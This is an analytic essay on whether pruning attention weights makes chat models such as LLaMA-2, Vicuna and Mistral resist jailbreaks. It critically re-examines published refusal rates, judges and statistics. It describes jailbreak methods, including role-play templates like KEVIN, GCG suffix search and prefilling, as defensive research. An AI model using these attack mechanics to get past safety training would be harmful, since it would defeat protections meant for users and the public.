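# Whether pruning attention projections can reduce jailbreak vulnerability in language models

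## Attention projections, pruning and how jailbreak resistance is measured

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt or other manipulation that gets such a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Most defences add more training, a longer set of standing instructions, or a filter on inputs or outputs. Pruning instead removes chosen weights, the learned numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs, by permanently setting them to zero. Engineers developed pruning to make networks smaller and cheaper to run, and researchers have since tested whether it also makes jailbreaks fail more often. Some researchers prune only the attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, but most prune attention together with other parts of the network.

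It is not obvious why pruning attention projections would make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Safety training acts on the same weights that pruning removes, so pruning could weaken the model's refusals as easily as it could block jailbreaks. The effect depends on which weights experimenters remove and how many, and the reported effect depends too heavily on how they count a success.

### The attention layer

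A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. The main components of each block are an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to the vector it received, so a component that outputs only zeros leaves the vector unchanged.

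An attention layer has four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections, or $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Let $X$ be the matrix of token vectors, with one row for each of $T$ tokens and $D$ columns. Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025), in *TransMLA*, write the first step as

$$Q = XW_Q,\qquad K = XW_K,\qquad V = XW_V.$$

The layer then divides the columns of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ among $n_h$ attention heads, parallel units with $d_h$ columns each. The rows of $W_O$ fall into matching blocks $W_{O,1}, \dots, W_{O,n_h}$. Head $i$ outputs

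$$O_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_i\,W_{O,i},$$

and the output of the whole layer is the sum over heads, $O = \sum_{i=1}^{n_h} O_i$.

The product $Q_iK_i^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and a high score means that one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues note that the dot product of two vectors with $d$ independent components of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $d$, and they suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. In a model that generates text, the layer also sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token can use information from the tokens after it. The softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the row's total, which produces weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to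 average the value vectors, and $W_{O,i}$ maps the average back to the $D$ dimensions of the main vector.

Query and key projections determine which tokens a head attends to, while value and output projections determine what it copies from them. Suppose a token's scores for three visible tokens are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the first about 79% of the attention and each of the others about 11%. If pruning $W_Q$ lowers the first score from 2 to 1, the shares become 58%, 21% and 21%, so the head mixes the same values in different proportions. Pruning $W_V$ or $W_O$ changes the copied content but not the attention shares in that layer. Some evidence suggests that the two pairs also differ in what they store. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) adapted different attention projections of LLaMA-2 to medical texts and found more memorisation with value and output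 than with query and key. This result concerns recall of training data and does not settle which projections matter for refusal.

### Masking a head and zeroing its output block

Masking means switching off or scaling a component while the model runs, with the stored weights left as they are. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, masked heads by giving each one a variable $\xi_i$ with the value 0 or 1:

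$$O = \sum_{i=1}^{n_h} \xi_i\,O_i.$$

Setting $\xi_i = 0$ deletes one term from the sum. Setting $W_{O,i}$ to zero deletes the same term for every input, because $W_{O,i}$ is a factor in it. Masking a head therefore has the same effect on the model's behaviour as pruning its whole block of $W_O$, so an experiment on masked heads is also evidence about pruning that part of the output projection.

The same argument works for the head's slice of $W_V$ in a model without bias terms (constants added after the multiplication), such as LLaMA-2, but not for its slices of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Zeroing a head's query slice makes all its attention scores 0, so the softmax spreads attention evenly over the visible tokens. The head still adds an output to the main vector, computed from the plain average of those tokens' value vectors.

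Multiplying a head's output by a fixed number such as 0.5 likewise has the same effect as multiplying $W_{O,i}$ by 0.5. If the multiplier changes with the prompt, no single edit of the stored weights can reproduce the effect.

Michel and colleagues found that models can lose some attention heads with little harm. They masked the 96 heads in the encoder self-attention of a translation model one at a time, and only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount. Half of those 8 improved it. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with those whose $\xi_i$ least affected the model's error, they could cut about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, an early language model, before scores fell noticeably. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. These models were small and predated chat models, and the experiments measured translation and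 natural language inference. They show that some heads are redundant for ordinary tasks, but they don't show whether pruning affects safety.

### Magnitude pruning and the Wanda score

Removing single weights requires a rule for ranking them. Magnitude pruning uses the simplest one, which is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, argue that this rule suits large language models badly, because a few of the features inside them are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on a huge input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the two:

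$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in a set of sample texts. Removing only $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}X_j$ at each token, and the norm of that change over the sample texts equals the score $S_{ij}$.

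Wanda compares scores only within one output row, meaning among the weights that feed the same output. (Sun and colleagues write $W$ with one row per output. In the formulas for the attention layer above, where $X$ stands on the left, the same weights form a column.) For a target sparsity of 25%, every row loses the quarter of its weights with the lowest scores. Consider a row of four weights:

| Weight | Input norm | Wanda score |
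|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

At 25% sparsity, each method removes one weight from the row. Magnitude pruning removes −0.1, the smallest in absolute value. Wanda removes −0.3, which has the lowest score in the row, and keeps −0.1, which has the highest.

The difference between Wanda and magnitude pruning is large on real models. Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights in LLaMA-2 7B with each method, without retraining, and measured mean accuracy on seven standard tasks. The intact model scored 59.7%, the Wanda-pruned model 56.2% and the magnitude-pruned model 51.1%.

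The choice of sample texts, or calibration data, matters for safety experiments because it determines the input norms. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences of ordinary web text. A weight that is active mainly when somebody asks for something harmful could receive a low score on this text because it contains no such requests. Calibrating on safety-related prompts will produce a different ranking of the same weights.

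Comparing weights within rows also affects how many weights each head loses. In $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each row belongs to one head, so at 20% sparsity every head loses 20% of its weights in these matrices and none is removed entirely. In $W_O$, each row contains weights from all the heads, and Wanda ranks them together. A head with small outputs on the calibration text will have low scores there and can lose far more than 20% of its $W_O$ weights, which brings Wanda closer to masking that head than the overall sparsity suggests.

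### How much of the model the projections hold

A sparsity percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which weights it covers. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 blocks, and the layer listing in Savine shows four 4096 by 4096 attention projections in each. Each projection has 16.8 million weights, so together they have about 2.15 billion, or 32% of the model's 6.74 billion. The MLP layers have another 4.33 billion, and the small remainder is in the tables that translate between tokens and vectors.

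Pruning the attention projections to 20% sparsity removes about 430 million weights, or about 6% of the model. Pruning the attention and MLP layers together to 20% removes about 1.3 billion, only a third of which are in the attention projections. If a study that prunes both reports fewer jailbreaks, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from pruning attention unless the researchers also pruned attention alone. For comparison, one attention head has about 2.1 million weights across its four slices, or 0.03% of the model.

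These figures hold for models in which every head has its own keys and values. In the Llama 2 family, only the 34B and 70B models share keys and values between heads (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Vicuna 1.3, a chat model used repeatedly in pruning experiments, is derived from the first LLaMA. The smallest LLaMA has the same width of 4096, 32 heads and 32 layers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023).

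Newer models mostly use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as the predominant choice in modern large language models. If $g$ query heads share each key-value pair, $W_K$ and $W_V$ shrink by a factor of $g$ while $W_Q$ and $W_O$ keep their size. The total for one layer, with $H$ query heads, is then

$$2H\left(1+\frac{1}{g}\right)D\,d_h$$

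weights instead of $4HD\,d_h$, as *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) derives. Llama 3 8B, by the specification in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so $g = 4$ and its key and value projections measure 4096 by 1024. Its attention projections come to about 1.34 billion weights, roughly a sixth of the model, where LLaMA-2 7B has nearly a third.

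Pruning "20% of attention" is therefore a smaller operation on a recent model. Its effects are also less even, because four query heads now share each weight in $W_K$ or $W_V$. Zeroing one head's value slice would silence its whole group. Each query head still has its own block of $W_O$, so zeroing that block is still equivalent to masking the head.

### What the cut is for

Experiments on pruning and safety have different aims, and a result for one aim does not apply to the others.

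The original purpose of pruning is to remove weights that matter little. The experimenter ranks weights by their effect on ordinary text and removes the lowest-ranked ones, without considering harmful requests. Any gain in jailbreak resistance is therefore a side effect that needs explaining. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported such a gain after pruning the attention layers of chat models with Wanda. They attributed it to regularisation, the tendency of a constrained model to generalise better.

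To find and remove weights that support harmful answers, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes a variant of the Wanda score on a model's unsafe answers and again on its safe answers, then looks for weights with a high ratio of unsafe to safe score. Plain Wanda would keep such a weight if it also scored highly on ordinary text. Removing it could impair harmless answers too, because weights rarely serve only one purpose. For example, weights that help produce a harmful answer about poisons may also help produce a harmless one about household chemicals.

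Masking or scaling chosen heads changes the model's computation at run time and leaves the stored weights intact. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), for example, computes a multiplier for each selected head from that head's query vector and applies it before the output projection, but only while the model processes the prompt. Because the multiplier differs between prompts and between positions in one prompt, permanent pruning could not have the same effect. A success with this method is therefore stronger evidence that particular heads matter than that deleting weights helps.

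For any of these aims, a persuasive experiment needs controls. Pruning an equal amount at random would show whether the choice of weights mattered, and pruning an equal amount from the MLP layers would show whether targeting attention mattered.

### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as producing a harmful answer. Some papers report the opposite measure, such as the "attack rejection rate" in *AttentionSwitch*, which is high when the defence works.

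Refusal retention is whether the pruned model still refuses plainly harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. It needs separate testing because pruning could make a model more likely to refuse unusual prompts but less likely to refuse direct harmful requests.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better), or by having a second model rate the model's answers, often out of ten.

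All of these are necessary because a broken model can look safe. A model that produces only gibberish gives no harmful instructions. Si and colleagues saw a similar problem when they pruned Mistral-7B. The intact model gave unsafe answers to 22.8% of harmful test requests and had a utility score of 8.07. Pruning 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass reduced the unsafe rate to 11.2%, but it also reduced the utility score to 2.70.

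The other case is circuit breaking, a fine-tuning defence tested for comparison. It refused every harmless request in the over-refusal test. A paper that reported only safety and utility would have made the model look nearly perfect, because its unsafe rate was zero and its utility was 8.16, slightly above the intact model's.

Pruning could also lower a model's ASR without making it safer, by weakening its ability to follow long prompts. Many hand-written jailbreaks are long, and a model that loses track of them may miss the harmful request inside. Few utility benchmarks would catch this problem, since most of their questions are short. Hasan and colleagues checked for it by asking their pruned models to retrieve numbers from documents of about 2,000 tokens, longer than any of their jailbreak prompts.

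### The judge

Attack success rate (ASR) depends on who or what decides that an answer is harmful. Reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so most researchers use a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, or a language model with grading instructions. These methods can disagree most about garbled, evasive or half-finished answers, which pruning makes more common.

Pruning can appear to raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR) depending on what the judge counts as a success. Suppose an intact model receives 100 attacks, refuses 50 and gives a usable harmful answer to the other 50. After heavy pruning, it refuses 20, gives a harmful answer to 20 and produces nonsense for 60. ASR rises from 50% to 80% if the judge counts everything except a refusal as a success, but falls from 50% to 20% if it counts only harmful answers.

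Published studies differ in how they score incoherent responses. Hasan and colleagues counted a response as a successful jailbreak if the model attempted the task at all, even when the answer was irrelevant or wrong. This rule avoids counting incoherent attempts as safe, but it can overstate the danger. Si and colleagues used a safety classifier to find unsafe content, with refusal phrases as an additional check in labelling. Such a classifier is unlikely to flag nonsense, so their low unsafe rates are informative mainly because they also report utility and over-refusal. Attack success rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

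The measured success rate of jailbreak attempts also varies by chance. For $n$ independent attempts with a true success rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4 percentage points for 100 attempts at 20%. Attempts that put the same request into several templates are not independent, so the real error is larger than the formula gives. Si and colleagues measured a rate of 22.8% for intact Mistral-7B, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.0% to 27.8%. A shift of two or three points after pruning would be weak evidence that pruning had changed the model's resistance.

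### The attacks

The experiments use a small set of well-known attacks, which differ in how much they adapt to the model under test.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attack uses |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | Places the harmful request inside a fixed text, such as a role-play | Nothing from the model |
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Searches for a string of tokens to append to the request | The model's gradients, hence its weights |
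| AutoDAN | Evolves readable jailbreak prompts from hand-written ones with a genetic algorithm | The probability the model assigns to a compliant answer |
| PAIR | Has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each reply | The model's replies |
| TAP | Extends PAIR to a branching search and drops weak branches | The model's replies |
| Prefilling | Supplies the opening words of the model's own answer | Control over how the answer begins |

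(The P in TAP stands for pruning, but what it prunes is the tree of candidate prompts. No weights change.)

GCG is the clearest example of why an attack has to be rerun against the pruned model. The search fits a suffix, which usually looks like noise to a human reader, to one particular set of weights. Any change to the weights changes the function that the search optimised, so an old suffix may stop working, just as it might on a different model. If a collection of suffixes succeeded 40% of the time on the intact model and 5% of the time on the pruned one, those figures would measure how well the suffixes transfer between the two models. Anyone who can download the pruned weights can run a new search with their gradients, and it might reach 40% again. In that case, pruning would only have added some computing time to the attack.

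AutoDAN prompts can become outdated in the same way. PAIR and TAP adapt their prompts to the pruned model only if the attacking model queries it directly. Some researchers save time by replaying prompts from an earlier run, which makes the attack fixed. Templates and simple prefills are fixed from the start, so a lower ASR on them is a real improvement, but only against those texts, and somebody may write others. A fair comparison also sets the same limit on steps or queries for both models, since a search that stops early will make either of them look robust.

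## Pruning low-importance attention weights in LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral

The claim that pruning attention projections protects a model against jailbreaks comes from Hasan and colleagues, who presented it at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024. They removed the weights with the lowest Wanda scores, without looking for weights connected with harmful answers, and did not retrain the models.

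Hasan and colleagues pruned the attention layers of three chat models, each with about 7 billion weights, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 had ordinary fine-tuning and no RLHF.

### The tasks and the judge

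Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime and other security threats, hate speech, dangerous practices such as drug abuse, and unlawful behaviour. A third of the tasks in each category are of low severity, a third medium and a third high. They then put every task into ten hand-written jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. Four templates set up a role-play, three shift the model's attention to some other activity, and three claim a privileged mode of operation. (Other researchers reused the dataset in 2026 to test pruning guided by a safety prompt.)

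The KEVIN role-play template asks the model to answer as a user of the message board 4chan who has no regard for laws or morals. Asked to suggest drug combinations, the intact LLaMA-2 Chat did so in character. The model with 20% attention sparsity also began in character, with "Oh, man", but then refused in the usual LLaMA-2 wording. It had followed the template far enough to adopt the character's voice, so its refusal was not a failure to read the prompt.

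A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the responses into three classes. A response was "Refused" if the model being tested did not attempt the task and gave no relevant information, "Incomplete" if it attempted the task but its answer was irrelevant, inadequate or wrong, and "Correct" if it completed the task. "Incomplete" and "Correct" responses both count as successful jailbreaks.

The judge learned from 150 hand-labelled responses and matched the human labels on all 59 validation examples. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even with 59 randomly drawn examples, a judge with a true error rate of 5% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Hasan and colleagues instead picked the examples to cover every category and template. An error rate of a few per cent would matter only if the judge erred more often on one model's answers than on another's, but the effects here are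 also only a few percentage points.

### Refusals by LLaMA-2

LLaMA-2 Chat improved the most. Hasan and colleagues report that its refusal rate rose by 8.5% on average across the five categories. Jailbreak resistance increased up to 20% sparsity and then declined, and at 30% the pruned model did worse than the original.

Hasan and colleagues do not state whether 8.5% means percentage points or a relative increase, but an earlier version of the paper gives refusal rates for every template and category. In that version, they describe the pruning as a share of all the model's parameters, and the results appear to come from pruning the attention and MLP layers together. The table below averages their figures for LLaMA-2 over the five categories.

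| Template | Intact | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 61.8% | 83.6% | 62.2% |
| PERSONGPT | 72.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| SIM | 87.1% | 97.8% | 86.2% |
| DAN | 41.8% | 52.0% | 54.2% |
| CHARACTER | 58.2% | 63.6% | 54.2% |
| CODE | 55.1% | 59.6% | 36.4% |
| KEVIN | 70.2% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| TOMNJERRY | 48.0% | 48.9% | 16.9% |
| TRANSLATOR | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GAME | 30.7% | 26.7% | 10.2% |
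| Mean of ten templates | 62.5% | 68.9% | 57.7% |
| No template | 85.8% | 89.3% | 86.7% |

All-layer pruning to 20% thus raised refusals by 6.4 points, to 68.9%. The published version reports that attention-only pruning did better than all-layer pruning. If the intact model also refused 62.5% of prompts in the published experiment, a relative gain of 8.5% would bring attention-only pruning to only 67.8%. The 8.5% gain is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, which puts the refusal rate after attention-only pruning at about 71%.

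The gain varied widely between templates. AIM alone accounted for a third of the total gain from all-layer pruning. Refusals rose by less than three points on KEVIN, TOMNJERRY and TRANSLATOR, where they were already close to 100% on TRANSLATOR, and fell by four points on GAME. Because every template uses the same 225 tasks, the 2,250 prompts provide less evidence about new jailbreaks than their number suggests. Treating the ten templates as a sample of the templates somebody might write gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 12 points for the average gain. The gain is probably real for templates of this kind, but its size is very uncertain.

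The decline at 30% varies even more across templates. Refusals fell by 31 points on TOMNJERRY, 20 on GAME and 19 on CODE, but rose by 14 on PERSONGPT and 12 on DAN. Hasan and colleagues describe GAME and TOMNJERRY as their most complex templates, and they noticed that all the models, including the unpruned ones, gave less informative and less malicious answers to them. Their scoring rule counts a muddled attempt as a jailbreak, so some of the apparent drop in safety at 30% may consist of useless answers. Separate figures for "Incomplete" and "Correct" answers would settle this, but neither version of the paper reports them.

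When Hasan and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the tasks without any template (bottom row of the table), the intact model refused 193 of 225 and the 20% pruned model refused 201. Pruning all the layers therefore did not make the model more willing to answer direct harmful requests. The published version does not include this test for attention-only pruning.

This row also shows that the intact model answered 32 of the tasks when asked plainly, so an attacker needs no jailbreak for them. Of these, 20 were in the misinformation category, where the model refused only 56% of requests. Part of the measured gain could come from the pruned model refusing borderline requests somewhat more often in general, rather than from it getting better at recognizing harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

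Hasan and colleagues did not test harmless tasks in the same ten templates, which would have separated the two possibilities. If the pruned model also refused harmless tasks, such as discussing gardening in the voice of KEVIN, part of the gain would be over-refusal. None of their benchmarks measures over-refusal.

### Vicuna and Mistral

Pruning helped Vicuna moderately and Mistral hardly at all. Before pruning, both refused far less often than LLaMA-2, at most around 30% of the time in any category, and Mistral refused nothing in some cases. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the benefit of pruning depends on how much safety training a model has had. On this view, pruning strengthens existing refusal behavior, so a model that rarely refuses has little to gain.

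Three models are too few to establish such a relationship, and they differ in much more than safety training. One difference shows up in the paper's own measurements of perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Intact | 20% attention sparsity | 30% attention sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 6.943 | 7.158 | 7.259 |
| Vicuna 1.3 | 6.902 | 7.086 | 7.163 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 5.938 | 5.941 | 5.944 |

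At 30% sparsity, perplexity rose by 0.316 in LLaMA-2 but by only 0.006 in Mistral. Mistral's refusals may have stayed the same because pruning barely changed its behaviour in general, regardless of its safety training. Vicuna is a better comparison with LLaMA-2 because pruning affected it almost as much, yet its jailbreak resistance improved less. This fits the safety-training explanation, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

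A later pruning method that looks for the weights behind unsafe answers produced a large gain on Mistral. Mistral's result here therefore reflects which weights were pruned at least as much as the model itself.

### Attention layers against MLP layers

The experiment most relevant to attention projections is in the paper's appendix, where Hasan and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2 Chat to 20% sparsity in the attention layers only, the MLP layers only, or both. The attention-only model refused the most jailbreak prompts. In the earlier version of the paper, they had found that pruning both kinds of layer worked better than pruning the MLP layers alone.

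LLaMA-2's MLP layers hold twice as many weights as its attention projections, so the MLP-only model lost about 870 million weights and the attention-only model about 430 million. Attention-only pruning still had the larger effect. The all-layer model lost a similar set of attention weights plus the MLP weights, yet it gained less than the attention-only model (about 6.4 points against 8.5, if the baselines match). This suggests that MLP pruning contributed nothing to the gain and may have reduced it, although a gap of two points could easily be noise.

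However, pruning to the same sparsity can change a model by different amounts, depending on which layers are pruned. Both versions of the paper give the same WikiText perplexity for the intact LLaMA-2, so their pruned models are comparable on this measure. Attention-only pruning to 20% raised perplexity from 6.94 to 7.16, and all-layer pruning raised it to 7.17. Nearly all of the increase came from the attention layers, which hold only a third of the weights. The attention-only model may have resisted jailbreaks better than the MLP-only model simply because pruning had changed it more.

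A fairer test would prune the MLP layers harder, until perplexity also reached 7.16, and then compare refusals. Pruning attention weights at random to the same perplexity would show whether the Wanda ranking mattered. Hasan and colleagues ran neither test, and they compared layers only on LLaMA-2 at 20% pruning.

They also never pruned the four projections separately. Every attention-only model had all its attention layers pruned, and no experiment pruned $W_Q$ and $W_K$ while leaving $W_V$ and $W_O$ intact, or the reverse. The experiment therefore supports a claim only about attention layers as a whole. The gain could come from any of the four projections or from a combination. It could also come mostly from a few attention heads with small outputs, which can lose far more than 20% of their $W_O$ weights under Wanda.

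Wang has posted pruned LLaMA-2 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the user name wang7776. They include *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf-20-attention-sparsity* and *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf-20-sparsity*, whose name does not mention attention. Zeroed weights are easy to locate in such files, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could extend the comparison by restoring the original values in one projection at a time and rerunning the 2,250 prompts.

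### Costs on ordinary tasks

For LLaMA-2 Chat, the losses on standard benchmarks were small at 20% sparsity and clearer at 30%. These are the figures from Hasan and colleagues for attention-only pruning:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Intact | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 48.32 | 48.10 | 47.49 | 47.04 |
| ARC | School science questions | 52.90 | 52.90 | 53.41 | 53.41 |
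| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 78.55 | 78.18 | 77.91 | 76.87 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 45.57 | 45.40 | 45.84 | 45.02 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.74 | 71.43 | 70.72 | 71.03 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 19.71 | 17.82 | 18.20 | 15.47 |
| AltQA | Finding numbers in long documents | 52.19 | 52.63 | 51.97 | 48.68 |
| WikiText perplexity | Predicting ordinary text (lower is better) | 6.943 | 7.019 | 7.158 | 7.259 |

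Pruning hurt mathematics scores most. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the scores correspond to 260 correct answers for the intact model, 240 at 20% pruning and 204 at 30%. The drop of 20 could be chance, but the drop of 56, more than a fifth of the intact model's correct answers, is too large for that. Retrieval from long documents did not decline at 20% and fell by 3.5 points at 30%.

Hasan and colleagues argue from these scores that the pruned models did not become safer by understanding less. This is reasonable at 20% sparsity, particularly since every template is much shorter than the documents in AltQA. But most of these benchmarks require only a short answer or a choice between options, and none tests whether the model can keep up a role or follow layered instructions over a long reply, as many jailbreak templates require. Hasan and colleagues checked free-form answers only by reading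 sample responses, in which they saw no significant loss of quality.

The mathematics scores also depend heavily on the test format. In the earlier version, Hasan and colleagues gave the models five worked examples before each GSM8K problem. The intact LLaMA-2 scored 7.35% and the 20% pruned model 17.82%, which they interpreted as an improvement from pruning. In the published version, which gave no worked examples, the same intact model scored 19.71% and pruning made it slightly worse. Vicuna showed the same reversal. The intact model evidently handled the five-example format badly, and the apparent benefit of pruning disappeared when the examples were removed. The two versions also pruned different layers, but that cannot explain the change in the intact model's score. The safety results may also depend on format, since they too rest on a fixed set of prompts in fixed formats.

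### The GCG attack

Hasan and colleagues also ran GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, because fixed templates cannot show how well a pruned model resists an attacker who adapts to it. They attacked the intact LLaMA-2 and four pruned versions in the single-model setting, with up to 500 search steps per target, and labelled all the answers by hand. This took so many resources that they used only the first ten harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard list published with GCG.

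| Attention sparsity | GCG successes out of 10 | Reported p-value against the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | – |
| 10% | 5 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.00 |

The paper presents the zero at 30% as a statistically significant improvement. The reported p-values match a two-proportion z-test, which assumes samples large enough for the difference to follow a normal distribution. With ten targets per model that assumption fails. Fisher's exact test needs no such approximation. Four successes occurred in the two groups of ten combined, and the chance that all four would fall in the intact group is

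$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{210}{4845} \approx 0.043.$$

This p-value is one-sided, which assumes a decision in advance to look only for improvement. The two-sided value is 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. There were also four comparisons, any of which could have produced a striking result by chance. The simplest correction, multiplying by four, gives about 0.17 one-sided and 0.35 two-sided.

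The weakness also shows in how often chance alone would produce a model with zero successes. If pruning made no difference and GCG succeeded on all five models at the table's overall rate of 34% (17 of 50), at least one model would show zero successes in about 8% of such experiments.

The pattern across sparsities is also odd. Success rose back to 4 at 40%, and the only good result came at 30%, where resistance to the hand-written templates had fallen below that of the intact model. Hasan and colleagues suggest that GCG is a more efficient attack and needs stronger regularisation to counter it. This would explain a peak at a higher sparsity, but they had no reason to predict it beforehand, and pruning had no effect on GCG at 20%, the level they otherwise favour. A run with 100 targets per model would have settled the question. The present results are not good evidence that attention pruning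 defends against GCG.

### AdvBench requests in the same templates

Hasan and colleagues also inserted the AdvBench requests into their own templates, for a total of 5,720 prompts. (AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so this number corresponds to eleven versions of each, presumably the ten templates and the bare request.) LLaMA-2 refused nearly everything:

| Attention sparsity | Refusals | Non-refusals |
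|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,699 | 21 |
| 10% | 5,704 | 16 |
| 20% | 5,706 | 14 |
| 30% | 5,695 | 25 |

The curve has the same shape as on the main dataset, peaking at 20% pruning and declining at 30%. But the improvement is only seven prompts. If the two models were equally safe and 35 non-refusals were divided randomly between them, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time. The paper's abstract claims that pruning is effective against manual jailbreaks on AdvBench, which is a much stronger claim than this result supports.

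The experiment does show how much the choice of requests matters. The same templates jailbroke the intact LLaMA-2 on more than a third of the main dataset but on fewer than 0.4% of AdvBench prompts. AdvBench requests are openly harmful, and LLaMA-2 refuses them in almost any template. The 225 new tasks include many that the model treats as borderline. Pruning could reduce jailbreaks only on these borderline tasks, which is another reason to test for over-refusal.

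### The regularisation explanation

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. They propose that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary form, and that a jailbreak template makes a request less like the training examples. A model with less capacity for irrelevant detail should then be less affected by the template and apply its safety training more consistently. They offer four pieces of evidence.

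Only one of the four is a controlled experiment on generalisation, and it does not involve a language model. Hasan and colleagues fitted linear regressions to artificial data with strongly correlated input features, removed the 30% of coefficients with the lowest Wanda scores, and compared prediction errors on new data. They varied the number of features (20, 200 or 1,000), the noise in the outcome and the degree of correlation, and ran 60 trials in each of the twelve settings. Pruning lowered the average error in eleven settings, nine of them with a p-value below 0.05.

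The improvements were tiny. The largest was about 2%, from 1.48 to 1.45, and in several settings the error fell by less than 0.1%. It rose in one setting, from 2.50 to 2.56. Another problem with the design is that every feature in these data is the same random signal plus a small perturbation of equal variance. The features therefore have nearly equal norms, so the Wanda score ranks weights almost exactly as their absolute values would, and the experiment effectively tests magnitude pruning. It shows that cutting small coefficients can slightly reduce error in a noisy regression, but not whether pruning has a similar effect on refusals in a chat model.

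The other three pieces of evidence come from LLaMA-2 itself, and all are correlations. Two of them concern attention patterns. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the entropy of that token's attention is

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log \alpha_{ij}.$$

Attention entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and largest when the attention is spread evenly. Averaged over prompts, layers and heads, entropy was lower in the pruned models, so their attention was more concentrated, but the differences were no larger than about 0.035. For comparison, attention spread evenly over 200 tokens has an entropy of about 5.3 with natural logarithms.

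Concentrated attention would help only if it settled on the right words. Hasan and colleagues devised a metric called IgnoreJailbreak to check this. Let $T_x$ be the positions in prompt $x$ that hold the harmful task, and let $a_x(i,j)$ be the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, added up over all layers and heads. Then

$$\text{IgnoreJailbreak} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_{i \in T_x} \sum_{j \in T_x} a_x(i,j)}{\sum_x \sum_{i \in T_x} \sum_{j} a_x(i,j)}.$$

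The ratio is the share of task tokens' attention that goes to other task tokens instead of the surrounding template. Pruning increased this share, which peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusals. But across all models and categories it stayed between roughly 2.6% and 3.3%, so a change of well under one percentage point would have to explain a gain of 8.5 points in refusals. That is possible if a few important heads changed a lot and averaging over all 1,024 heads diluted the effect, but the paper does not break the metric down by head.

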